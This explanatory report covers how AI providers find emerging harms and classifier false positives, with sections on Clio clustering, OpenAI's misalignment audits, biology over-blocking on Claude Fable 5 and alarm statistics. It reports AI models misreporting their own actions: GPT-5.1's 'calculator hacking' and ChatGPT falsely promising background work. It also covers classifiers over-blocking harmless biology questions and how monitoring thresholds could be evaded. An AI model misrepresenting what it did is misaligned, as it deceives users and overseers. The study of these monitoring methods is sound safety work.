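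Anthropic's staff compared 200 conversations with their summaries and found that 96% of the summaries were accurate. The most common error was leaving out some of the requests in a long conversation on several topics. In those cases the model usually kept the more harmful requests, which is preferable for safety work.

The summaries are also supposed to omit names and other proper nouns to protect privacy, so Clio might not group 40 conversations that spread the same rumour about one politician.

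### K-means and HDBSCAN

The next step is to turn each summary into an embedding, which in Clio is a list of 768 numbers. Software can then treat the summaries as points in space and look for groups of nearby points. Clio does this with k-means.

1. An analyst chooses the number of clusters, k, and the software places k centres among the points.
2. Each point joins the cluster with the nearest centre.
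3. Each centre moves to the average position of its points.
4. The software repeats steps 2 and 3 until the clusters stop changing.

K-means puts every point in a cluster, even if it fits poorly. For example, if seven points lie on a line at 1, 2, 3, 10, 11, 12 and 20, and k is 2, the best solution groups 1, 2 and 3 together and puts 20 with 10, 11 and 12. Including 20 moves the second cluster's centre from 11 to 13.25.

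HDBSCAN finds dense groups of points separated by sparse areas. The analyst sets a minimum cluster size instead of the number of clusters, and the software labels isolated points as noise. Given the values 1, 2, 3, 10, 11, 12 and 20 and a minimum size of three, it would put 1, 2 and 3 in one cluster and 10, 11 and 12 in another, and leave out 20.

HDBSCAN, which seems suited to finding something unusual, relies on gaps between groups. Tamkin and colleagues tried several methods and found that k-means worked "surprisingly well", because types of conversation blend into one another without clear gaps. They tested HDBSCAN at a later stage, for arranging finished clusters into broader categories, and found that Claude did this better. They do not report comparing k-means and HDBSCAN directly for the first grouping of conversations. A team could reasonably use k-means for an overview of all traffic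 and HDBSCAN for conversations that fit none of the existing clusters, where small dense groups are more likely to stand out.

The value of k affects how small a group the team can find. Anthropic's cost estimate assumes about 100 conversations per cluster. At that size, four bad answers about children's doses would probably end up in a larger cluster about children's medicines. Anthropic keeps its values of k secret because abusers could use them to work out how much coordinated traffic would escape notice.

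### Labelling the clusters and checking them by hand

To label a cluster, Claude reads 50 summaries from it and the 50 nearest summaries outside it, which help it choose a name that distinguishes the cluster from similar ones. A large run produces thousands of clusters, so Claude also sorts them into broader categories that analysts can browse from the top down.

Anthropic's staff checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to clusters and found that, on average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. The cluster names were accurate for 99% of clusters from random traffic and 96% of those from flagged traffic. The inaccurate names for flagged traffic were usually too general about the type of harm. A name such as "requests for harmful medical information" could lead reviewers to mistake a new problem for a known one.

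An accurate label can also fail to show the harm. Anthropic describes an app studio that used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles. At least 25,000 people chatted with them in two weeks. The studio advertised its service as fully human. Its instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception. "Companion role-play" would have been a fair label for a cluster of these conversations, and an analyst looking for fraud would probably have skipped it. The number of conversations per account and the payment details would have been better clues.

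Someone should read the original conversations before deciding what a cluster contains. A good selection includes conversations from near the cluster's centre, at its edge and just outside it. The reviewer records how many are harmful and whether the harmful ones share a cause. For example, if half the bad dosing answers came from a faulty web page that the model had retrieved and half from the model itself, the company would have two problems to fix.

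Once a harm is confirmed, the team adds it to the list. They define it with examples of what does and doesn't count, write instructions for a grader, and run the grader on stored conversations to find when the problem began. Williams and colleagues add any important new type to their taxonomy and then freeze the grader's instructions, so that they measure that type the same way before and after a model's release.

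### Clio's accuracy, cost and privacy

To test Clio's whole process, Anthropic generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy was above 92% in every language.

This is good evidence that Clio can sort conversations, but weaker evidence that it can discover new categories. Clio formed small clusters without help, but the researchers then gave it the 20 correct topics and had it match each cluster to one. The topics also averaged nearly 1,000 conversations each, whereas a new harm usually appears in few conversations and has no prepared category.

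Tamkin and colleagues also ran Clio without giving it the topics, and judged the results by eye. Most were sensible. For example, Clio put many requests for help with academic cheating in a category about cheating and avoiding detection. But it put a significant share of questions about geopolitics in a category that also covered troubleshooting technology.

Accuracy fell to 84% on 19,488 artificial conversations about harmful subjects, so the error rate was more than twice as high on the material that matters most for safety. Part of the drop probably comes from the test itself, because Claude tended to avoid writing realistic harmful conversations and some of the 18 categories overlapped, such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice.

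Clio is cheap to run. Anthropic estimated that processing 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, including $45 for the summaries. At that rate, processing all 10 million of the hypothetical service's weekly conversations would cost about $4,900. The estimate assumes that conversations average 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words. Summarising a 100,000-token coding-agent session would cost more than 50 times as much as summarising an average conversation.

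Four layers protect users' privacy in Clio's ordinary runs:

- The model leaves private details out of each summary.
- The software discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations.
- The model leaves private details out of the cluster descriptions.
- Another model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the original texts contained private information, as did 1.5% of the summaries. An automated checker found none in the cluster descriptions.

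In safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum cluster size, which could hide a dangerous group of three accounts, and also skips the final check. The reassuring privacy results come from runs with all four layers, so they don't show how much private information staff see in a safety run. A company that copies this arrangement should test the privacy of its safety runs separately and log who opens the results.

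### Following clusters from week to week

Clio's interface can colour clusters by growth rate, but the rate means little unless this week's cluster is the same as last week's. K-means doesn't guarantee this because it usually starts from randomly placed centres, so two runs on identical conversations can draw different boundaries. If 40 similar conversations form one cluster on Monday and the next run splits them into groups of 22 and 18, a chart that follows the larger group will show a fall of almost half. The model may also describe the same cluster in different words after each run, which makes clusters harder to match.

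A more stable method keeps the old clusters and looks for conversations that don't fit them.

1. The team clusters a month of traffic and saves the centres. For each one it also saves a radius that contains, say, 99% of the cluster's members.
2. Software assigns each new conversation to the nearest saved centre if it falls within the radius.
3. Conversations outside every radius go into a leftover pile. Even if nothing has changed, up to about 1% of traffic will land there, so the team looks for a rise above the usual level.
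4. The team clusters the leftover pile and reads the resulting groups. Each confirmed group gets a permanent number and its own saved centre.

A new harm can fall inside an old cluster. For example, the bad dosing answers might be close enough to ordinary questions about children's medicines to fall within that cluster's radius. The team should also track what share of the replies in each old cluster a grader considers harmful.

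After some months the saved centres will fit the traffic badly, and the team will have to cluster everything again. To match the new clusters with the old ones, it can assign the same week of conversations to both the old centres and the new ones. If 150 of the 200 conversations in a "new" cluster would have gone to old cluster 17, the cluster is mostly a piece of cluster 17, and the team should add the pieces together before calculating growth. If most of the 200 came from the leftover pile, the cluster is probably new.

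The team can also repeat the clustering several times from different starting centres. It should be wary of any group that appears in only one run.

### A cluster that grows from 4 to 40

Suppose the company randomly samples one million conversations a week, a tenth of its traffic. A grader marks every reply that could cause harm, including bad advice in answer to innocent questions. It marks about 1,000 replies a week, or 0.1%. In week 5, a new cluster of 40 replies forms among the marked replies that fit no existing cluster, all giving bad advice on children's doses. The team applies the new cluster's centre and radius to the stored embeddings from earlier weeks and gets these counts.

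| Week | New cluster | Other marked replies | All marked replies | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 996 | 1,000 | 0.100% |
| 2 | 7 | 1,013 | 1,020 | 0.102% |
| 3 | 12 | 976 | 988 | 0.099% |
| 4 | 22 | 1,003 | 1,025 | 0.103% |
| 5 | 40 | 990 | 1,030 | 0.103% |

The cluster has grown tenfold, while the total has risen by 3%. In most weeks the total would fall between about 940 and 1,060 by chance alone, so nobody looking at the overall harm rate would have a reason to investigate.

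Because the sample covers a tenth of traffic, the 40 cases represent about 400 conversations in week 5. The cluster is doubling roughly every eight days. At that pace the sample would contain 71 cases in week 6 and 126 in week 7, when the overall rate would probably begin to look unusual. Tracking the cluster therefore gives the team about two weeks' warning. Without a fix, about 2,000 more conversations would contain the bad advice in that time. The team can also learn from the cluster what has gone wrong, which they could not learn from the overall rate.

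The tenfold figure is probably too high. The software drew the cluster's boundary around conversations from week 5, so it is more likely to leave out similar conversations from earlier weeks. A grader should read the conversations just outside the boundary in every week. If this adds three cases to week 1 and one to week 5, the count grows from 7 to 41, about sixfold. That is still alarming, but a team that skipped this check would exaggerate the growth of almost every new cluster it found.

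### Deciding which clusters to read first

A large service will produce more growing clusters than people can read, so it helps to rank them by growth, severity and distance from known categories. The table shows four clusters of marked replies from week 5. The growth figures use Williams and colleagues' half-case adjustment, so that a cluster with no cases in week 4 would still have one. A grader scores severity from 1 to 5. Distance runs from 0, for a cluster identical to a known category, to 1, for a cluster that has nothing in common with any known category.

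| Cluster | Week 4 | Week 5 | Growth | Severity | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice on children's doses | 22 | 40 | 1.8 | 4 | 0.45 |
| Insults about a football team | 30 | 90 | 3.0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Instructions for breaking into cars | 210 | 205 | 1.0 | 3 | 0.05 |
| Riddles in an invented language | 2 | 35 | 14.2 | 1 | 0.70 |

Setting aside clusters below a severity of 3 and sorting the rest by growth puts the dosing advice first. This rule is better than multiplying the three figures into a single score, which would put the riddles first with 9.9, against 3.2 for the dosing advice, although the riddles are harmless and the grader marked them by mistake.

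Distance is more useful for deciding who should handle a cluster. The instructions for breaking into cars are close to a known category, so they should go to whoever maintains the classifier for that category. No one maintains a classifier for the dosing advice, so someone will have to write a new definition.

The severity scores come from a model that may not recognise an unfamiliar harm. In Anthropic's check of 200 conversations, Claude's scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human ones, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is good enough to sort a queue, but the team should still read a few conversations from fast-growing clusters that scored low.

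### Starting from users who become unhappy

Users' reactions provide another way to find unlisted problems. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI had reasoning models search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood had worsened. Without being told which kinds of failure to look for, the models then judged whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that might explain the change, and grouped the problems they found.

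Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. In one case, ChatGPT said it would work in the background and deliver a result later. It could not do this, and the user waited for hours. In another, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro. ChatGPT wrote one that deleted entire rows, and the user lost all their data. The second mistake would have been hard to spot without the user's next message.

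A doubled rate is useful but modest. If a reviewer needs to read 200 ordinary conversations to find one violation, they would need to read about 100 with worsening mood. Sheahan gives no base rate, so the real numbers could be much higher or lower. Searching only conversations with worsening mood may also miss most violations. If mood worsens in 5% of conversations and those are twice as likely as the others to contain a violation, they contain only about 10% of all violations.

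The method is particularly weak at finding misuse, since a person who wants help with a crime and gets it has no reason to be upset. It caught one possible romance scam, in which a user asked ChatGPT to polish a message requesting a gift card. The model flagged the conversation only because the message described distress, and Sheahan calls this a fortunate catch.

As a check, OpenAI compared the problems found in conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The judges found, for instance, that GPT-5's tone was less colloquial than GPT-4o's, which users had complained about on social media. This agreement suggests that the judges respond to real differences between models, but it doesn't show how many unknown problems they miss.

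In a separate test with human labels, GPT-5 was better than the older o3 and o1 models at finding real problems without raising false alarms. A company that upgrades its judge should therefore expect to find more problems even if its product hasn't changed.

### How OpenAI's audit found calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model used its browser tool for arithmetic while acting as if it had searched the web. The evidence is in how the model used the tool, so the behavior is hard to find from the topics of requests or the moods of users. People ask questions that involve arithmetic on every subject, so clustering by request would scatter the cases. The answer may also be correct, which would give the user no reason to complain.

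Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. To test whether OpenAI could have found it earlier, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write new replies to conversations users had held with GPT-5. An automated auditor searched these replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour and found calculator hacking. The new model produced the behaviour when given realistic questions, so the original conversations did not need to contain it.

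OpenAI ran this test after the release, so the result shows only that the audit would have found the problem in time. Calculator hacking was also easy to find because it had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Williams and colleagues describe the result as limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity, since it rests on one fairly common behaviour. They found no new type of misbehaviour in real conversations with GPT-5.4, but one earlier success is not enough to tell whether the audit missed any.

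This kind of audit needs more than the visible conversation. The graders for misaligned actions also read the model's reasoning, which is the text it produces before it answers. A company that stores only prompts and replies could easily miss a model that misrepresents what it did, so it would also have to log tool calls and reasoning. Even those logs may not be enough if future models reveal less of their reasoning.

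### Weapons software and biology research

In September 2026, Anthropic reported a new category of misuse, the development of software for conventional weapons such as missiles, armed drones and bombs. It had identified the category since its previous threat report in November 2025. The new report describes six cases, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In the Yemeni case, a group used Claude to write guidance software and test-fired a rocket. The test appears to have failed, and the group asked Claude why within hours.

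These cases would be difficult to find by clustering single conversations. The weapons developers split their work across many sessions to hide its purpose. One of the Russian cases involved buying goods for defence customers through intermediaries, and each request for a price or a supplier looked mundane. A group that built software for a drone swarm had nine accounts and used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. Summarising each account's activity over a month, instead of each conversation, would have made some of this easier to see, though the team would still have needed to look at the right one of the drone group's accounts.

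Anthropic says it found the weapons-development cases through internal investigations into suspected misuse of that kind, so its investigators already knew what they were looking for. The report doesn't show whether such misuse is increasing, because it presents six selected cases with no denominator and no earlier count for comparison.

A company can start to measure a harm once it has named it. Anthropic added classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes new tests that cover tasks such as locating people from fragments of information and engineering drones to strike moving targets. The new classifiers will probably cause a jump in recorded weapons cases even if misuse stays the same.

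In the same threat report, Anthropic counted about 35 separate biology research projects in 30 days of past use that it tied to institutions of adversarial states. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could have served harmful as well as helpful ends. Because the count covers only projects linked to certain institutions, it is a poor measure of how often people misuse Claude for biology. If Anthropic repeated the search every month with the same rules and reported the concerning projects separately, the figures could show a trend.

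### Harms that happen only once

Clio is little help with a single extreme case because clustering depends on repetition. Tamkin and colleagues add that it cannot prove a harmful pattern is absent. Simulated deployment can also miss rare behaviours. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. In a service with 10 million conversations a week and five replies in each, a behaviour just below that threshold could still occur almost 250 times a week.

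Some one-off events will appear among the replies that fit no cluster. The team should have people read the most severe of these replies one by one. If 30 of the 1,000 replies marked in a week fit no cluster and have the highest severity score, reading them takes about an hour.

A random sample of 10% of traffic has a 90% chance of missing an unsafe output that occurs only once. For harms such as help with a biological weapon, where one success could be disastrous, the company needs a classifier that checks every conversation. That classifier will also miss some cases, particularly if the attack method is new.

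## Finding where false positives concentrate

The hypothetical service's classifier wrongly flags about 10,000 of its 10 million harmless conversations a week, or 0.1%. Suppose every flag leads to a block, and 4,000 of the wrongly flagged conversations come from pharmacists and pharmacy students, who have 50,000 harmless conversations a week in total. Their false positive rate is 8%, compared with about 0.06% for everyone else.

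If the errors were independent, a pharmacist with 20 conversations a week would have an 81% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once, compared with about 1% for other users. In practice the errors would probably cluster even more, because someone who asks about overdoses once is likely to ask again. This concentration also makes the problem easier to fix, since correcting how the classifier treats pharmacy questions could remove up to 40% of the service's false positives.

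### Calculating a rate for each group

The team can start with the random sample of blocked conversations that it already labels to estimate precision, and split it by topic, language, profession and product. The log should contain the language and product, and clustering can supply the topics. Profession is harder to determine because users rarely state it. Some nurses, for example, will mention their job only when they try again after a block. A model that infers profession from the conversation would then find many nurses among blocked users and few among the rest, and the team would overestimate nurses' false positive rate. A business customer's industry is a less precise indicator of profession, but it doesn't have this bias.

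For each group,

false positive rate = B × h / H

where B is the number of blocks in the group, h is the share of its labelled blocks that turn out to be harmless, and H is the number of harmless conversations in the group, blocked or not. The table splits the service's 19,000 weekly blocks by topic.

| Topic | Harmless conversations | Wrong blocks | Correct blocks | Share of blocks that are wrong | False positive rate |
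|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | 50,000 | 4,000 | 80 | 98% | 8% |
| Sport | 1,000,000 | 100 | 2 | 98% | 0.01% |
| Security programming | 200,000 | 1,400 | 1,400 | 50% | 0.7% |
| Everything else | 8,750,000 | 4,500 | 7,518 | 37% | 0.05% |

A harmless conversation about pharmacy is 800 times as likely to be blocked as one about sport. A team that looked only at the share of blocks that are wrong would miss this difference, because that share is the same for both topics. Hardly anyone breaks the rules while discussing sport, so the few blocks there are nearly all mistakes.

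A random sample of 1,000 blocks would contain about 215 on pharmacy and only five on sport. For small groups, the team can label a fixed number of blocks from each, say 50, and weight the results as in a stratified sample. If the team compares hundreds of groups, some will look bad by chance, so it should recheck the worst ones on new data.

Text the user didn't write can trigger a block. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 also check files, search results, stored memories and content from connected services. If a hospital's software attaches the same drug safety sheet to every conversation, one paragraph in it could cause hundreds of wrong blocks on unrelated questions. The log should record which piece of text triggered the classifier.

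### Comparing flags with a second score

Labelling by hand covers only a few thousand conversations. To search more widely, Tamkin and colleagues took a random sample of Claude.ai conversations, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how concerning each one was on a scale from 1 to 5, and grouped the conversations with Clio. For each cluster, they compared the average of these independent ratings with the share of conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged.

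Across clusters, flag rate and concern had a correlation of 0.71, so differences in concern accounted for about half the variation in flag rates. The clusters where the two measures disagree are the useful ones, because a high flag rate with low concern suggests false positives and a low flag rate with high concern suggests false negatives.

The classifiers often flagged three kinds of harmless conversation. The first was advice on résumés and job applications, possibly because these contain many personal details, which also appear when someone is tracking a person. The second was programming questions related to security or networking. The third was combat statistics for creatures in the fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons, which may list weapons, attacks and damage. A company probably wouldn't think to test for this in advance.

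The comparison also showed clusters where the classifiers missed conversations. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. They also often missed translations of sexually explicit text, which Anthropic's policy forbids too.

These percentages are flag rates, so they don't directly measure recall. If only half of the role-play conversations broke the policy and every flag was correct, the classifiers caught 62% of the violations. A missed conversation also may not have produced harmful output, because the model could still have refused. Anthropic also runs other classifiers that the comparison left out.

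The larger weakness is that Tamkin and colleagues treated Claude's score as the ground truth. Claude's scores had agreed fairly well with human ones in an earlier check, but comparing them with the classifiers' flags can't reveal a mistake that Claude and the classifiers share. If both misclassified medical questions about poisons as threats, the cluster would have a high flag rate and a high concern score, and nobody would investigate it. People should therefore read some conversations from clusters where the two measures agree, as well as from those where they don't.

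### Why a flag rate is not a false positive rate

Anthropic has published two production figures. *Constitutional Classifiers* reported a 0.38 percentage point increase in refusals, which was not statistically significant. Cunningham and colleagues reported a 0.05% flag rate for the 2026 version.

Both figures can include requests that the classifier was right to stop, so neither is a false positive rate. The 2026 system's false positive rate was about 0.04% if one flag in five was correct, and about 0.01% if four in five were. Cunningham and colleagues report no labels that would show how many flags were correct.

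The same ambiguity affects comparisons between designs. Two intermediate versions of the system flagged 0.038% and 0.036% of traffic, less than the final version did. Cunningham and colleagues treat a lower rate as better, but the final version may have wrongly flagged more harmless requests, or it may have caught violations that the others missed.

The 0.05% figure also limits only the average false positive rate, not the rate for a particular group. If 1% of traffic were about biology and all the flags were on that traffic, 5% of it would be flagged.

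### Languages and dialects

The two published rates cover all traffic together, so they can't show whether speakers of some languages suffer more errors than others. To train its first Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic had Claude write artificial prompts and then translated them into different languages. Error rates are worth checking by language because translated English may not resemble the slang of a dialect or the way bilingual people mix two languages in one message.

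A team can use matched prompts to test whether a classifier blocks more harmless requests in one language than in another. For example, it could have professional translators translate 1,000 harmless English requests into Portuguese, then run both sets through the classifier. If the classifier blocks two in English and 15 in Portuguese, the language is the likely cause because the requests are the same. For dialects, native speakers should write the requests in their own words. They should also label a sample of requests blocked in live traffic, since a grader model may misclassify the same phrases that the classifier does.

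Live rates need more careful interpretation because speakers of different languages ask about different things. Tamkin and colleagues found that conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely to concern care of the elderly. Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks 1% of medical conversations and 0.05% of all others, whatever the language. If 10% of Japanese conversations and 2% of English ones are medical, the false positive rate is 0.145% in Japanese and 0.069% in English. The Japanese rate is about twice as high even though the classifier treats the two languages identically. Comparing languages within each topic would reveal this and show that the classifier needs fixing on medical conversations. Until it is fixed, Japanese speakers would still be wrongly blocked about twice as often.

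### Biology questions on Claude Fable 5

In the clearest recent case of concentrated blocking, Anthropic deliberately launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). When the biology classifier fires, a less capable model, Opus 5, answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. A fallback could look like a successful answer in a log that doesn't record which model replied.

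Blocking was uneven across subjects in outside tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The tests differed, but a reader who saw only the 8% figure would not have known that a biologist could hardly use the model for work.

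A small anonymous study, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, broke the errors down further by subject before Anthropic loosened the classifier. It sent 120 harmless exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects, to Fable 5 through Anthropic's coding tool. The classifier blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, 11 in virology, nine in college chemistry and eight in college medicine. One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. The classifier blocked none of the 60 questions in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security. An older model, Opus 4.8, answered all 120 questions.

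The study's headline rate of 36% depends on its choice of subjects. On a service where the four affected subjects made up 2% of conversations, the same classifier would block about 1.4% overall. The study's claim that the classifier blocked school biology more than virology rests on four questions. If the two subjects were equally likely to be blocked, a gap at least that large would appear in about one test in ten. The difference between the four affected subjects, where 43 of 60 were blocked, and the others, where 0 of 60 were, is far too large to be chance.

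On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced a retrained classifier that reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Users should notice this mainly when they ask about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, and Anthropic says that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research. Here too, an average can hide a group that saw no improvement. If patients and students accounted for 85% of the old fallbacks and researchers for 15%, the whole reduction could have come without unblocking any requests from researchers.

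Whether a virologist's blocked request counts as a false positive depends on the policy. Anthropic deliberately blocks dual-use requests, which could serve either beneficial or harmful research. It also blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely harmless but close to the dual-use ones. According to its help page, biology is among the categories with the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. That could be true even if scientists are often blocked, because blocks on dual-use work are correct under the policy. To disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic also charges for requests in these categories that its classifiers stop before any output, so scientists may be charged for blocked requests.

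Graders therefore need more labels than "right" and "wrong". They could mark each blocked request as violating, dual-use, within the safety margin, or plainly harmless. The company could then report mistaken blocks separately from the overblocking it chose to accept.

Graders will not always be able to tell whether a blocked prompt was harmless. The Tom's Guide article *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes a scientist who wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus and study how it spreads and evades immunity. Such work can have legitimate purposes, and Anthropic could not determine the intentions of the researchers it blocked. It blocked them because they had also concealed their activity. If graders find 45 of 100 blocks harmless and cannot decide on 15, the company should report that between 45% and 60% of the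 blocks were wrong.

### What appeals can show

Users who lose their accounts can appeal, and each successful appeal is evidence of a possible mistake. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and the January and July 2026 editions of its successor page give the counts below. The last two columns are calculated from those counts.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
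|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold from the previous half-year, and overturned bans rose about 25-fold. People appealed at about the same rate as before, but their appeals succeeded three times as often. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake, become more lenient on appeal, or banned more people for reasons that are easy to disprove, but we can't tell from the counts which of these explanations is right.

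Appeal figures are a poor measure of classifier errors. Anthropic also bans accounts for breaking its terms of service or signing up from an unsupported location, and some appeals in one period concern bans from the period before. About 96% of bans in 2026 led to no appeal. Many of those accounts may have belonged to spammers who opened new ones, but others may have belonged to people who did not know how to appeal or could not write a convincing appeal.

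The 42,000 overturned bans are 0.4% of all bans. If the unappealed bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million bans would be wrong. The true number is probably well below that, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal. Anthropic could narrow the range by reviewing a random sample of the unappealed bans. Splitting the results by language and reason for the ban would also show whether errors are concentrated in particular categories, which company-wide totals can't show.

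Complaints about individual blocks have similar problems. Anthropic invites users to report wrong blocks through a feedback button. These reports are useful for finding examples of false positives but are weak evidence of their rates, because a programmer who uses the product all day is more likely to complain than someone who asks one medical question and gives up.

### Choosing a threshold

Even after a team fixes obvious faults, some harmless and harmful requests will get similar scores. Lowering the threshold then catches more violations but also blocks more harmless requests. Suppose a service has 100,000 biology conversations a week, of which ten seek serious help with a weapon.

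| Blocking threshold | Violations caught | Harmless conversations blocked | Extra harmless blocks per extra violation caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 100 | – |
| 0.7 | 8 | 900 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 5,000 | 4,100 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 30,000 | 25,000 |

The last column matters most for choosing a threshold. At 0.3, the company blocks an average of 3,000 harmless conversations for each violation it catches, but catching the tenth violation alone requires 25,000 wrong blocks. A company that considers one missed violation as bad as 10,000 wrong blocks should lower the threshold only to 0.5, while one that considers it as bad as a million should go to 0.3.

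For ordinary rule-breaking, such as insults, hardly anyone would accept even 400 wrong blocks. The argument for accepting many more for biological weapons is that one success could kill a great many people, while a blocked user loses some time. Anthropic also argues that skilled attackers disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, so a classifier that allows everything harmless-looking will let them through. The company's assessments found that Fable 5 could significantly help such attackers. Blocking biology broadly also let Anthropic release the model for other uses weeks or months earlier, and a fallback inconveniences the user less than a refusal.

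False negatives are also dangerous. Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that hundreds of users asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after an upgrade. Experts who later examined some of the conversations reportedly judged some of the information dangerously accurate.

The argument against blocking is that wrong blocks can do serious harm. The same article reports that Claude's restrictions interfered with the work of researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) during a hantavirus outbreak. Delays to such work could also lead to deaths. OpenAI's executives have reportedly been reluctant to make their models refuse large numbers of biology questions because public-health workers and drug researchers rely on the answers. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates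 suspicious activity, notes in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the information used to create a bioweapon is also used to make an antidote or a vaccine.

A block may also fail to prevent the harm, because determined attackers can rephrase their requests. Researchers at Cisco got past the safeguards of several leading chatbots within five messages. If half the people behind the caught violations in the table found another way, the lowest threshold would produce 50,000 extra wrong blocks for each violation it prevented, instead of 25,000.

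The argument for strict blocking is convincing for a narrow set of catastrophic harms, though it depends on how much worse it is to miss a harmful request than to block a harmless one, which nobody can measure. It doesn't justify blocking a question about giraffes and natural selection, which is useless for making a weapon. Anthropic could unblock that question with almost no loss of safety once it had a better classifier. It would be harder to decide which of the remaining dual-use requests to block.

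OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now try to avoid part of that choice by vetting some users for access to advanced capabilities. Anthropic runs a verification programme that gives life scientists more permissive safeguards, and a similar one for security professionals has three levels of access. In 2025, Anthropic was already exempting some users from its classifiers after manually checking their organisation's legitimacy and security. Vetting should help established laboratories most. Students, independent researchers and people at small institutions may find it harder to qualify, and those who don't qualify will still face the broad classifier.

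Verified users need to be monitored separately. When 1,000 virologists move to looser safeguards, the false positive rate under the standard safeguards falls, even though the classifier treats the remaining users exactly as before.

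## Deciding whether a rise is real

Every rate described so far varies by chance. Suppose graders at the hypothetical service check 20,000 conversations a day, and staff confirm an average of 20 harmful outputs among them. They may find 14 on one day and 27 on another, although the underlying rate is the same. If the company investigated every count above 25, it would start a needless investigation about every nine days. If it investigated only counts of 40 or more, it would take about three weeks on average to notice that the mean had risen to 30.

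Three weeks is a long time to wait, because the sample covers only about one in 70 of the day's conversations, so ten extra harmful outputs in the sample represent about 700 across the service.

An alarm's performance is measured by its average run length, which is the average time until a false alarm when nothing has changed, and its detection delay, which is the time from a real change to the alarm. For a rule applied to each day separately, Ontario Tech University's *statistical quality control tipsheet* gives the average run length as 1/p, where p is the chance that a day's count crosses the limit. With a mean of 20, the chance of a count above 25 is 11%, so the average run length is the nine days mentioned earlier. Raising the limit makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. A team needs more data, or a rule that makes better use of its existing data, to improve one measure without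 worsening the other.

### The baseline

An alarm compares a new count with a baseline, the count the team would expect if nothing had changed. Estimating the baseline takes several weeks of data. With four weeks of counts averaging 20 a day, its standard error is about 0.85, so a team could easily estimate 19 when the true baseline is 20. A control chart built on 19 would raise false alarms nearly twice as often as one built on 20.

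A baseline that moves with the data can hide a slow rise. Suppose the team compares each day with the average of the previous 28, and harmful outputs grow by 1% a day. They double in ten weeks, but each day's count is only about 15% above its baseline, which rarely looks unusual. Comparing each day with a second, fixed baseline from a period the team has examined would reveal the growth.

Many services also have a weekly cycle. If the mean is 22 on weekdays and 15 at weekends, the daily average over the week is still 20, but a count of 28 is ordinary on a Tuesday but alarming on a Sunday. The team should compare each day's count with the expected count for that day of the week. It should also adjust for school terms and holidays, though a new service won't have the years of data needed to estimate their effects well.

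Launches of new models cause real rises in harmful outputs, but these may not last. Curious users and jailbreakers try a new model immediately, so harmful outputs might jump from 20 to 40 a day for a week and then fall back. The alarm should stay on during that week because people are receiving the harmful outputs. But the team should mark the release on the chart, compare the jump with earlier launches, and leave the week out of the baseline. Otherwise a four-week baseline would rise from 20 to 25 a day, and the next increase would be harder to see.

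If graders review only 10,000 conversations on a public holiday, the expected count falls to 10. Dividing by the sample size corrects for this, but a rate from a smaller sample varies more. Iowa State University's *IE 361 Module 30* (2015) gives the limits for a rate as λ ± 3√(λ/k), where λ is the expected count per unit of sample and k is the number of units. Taking a normal day's sample as one unit, the upper limit is 0.167% of conversations on a normal day and 0.195% on the holiday. A rate of 0.18% would therefore be a signal on a normal day but within ordinary variation on the holiday.

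### Two charts for the same five days

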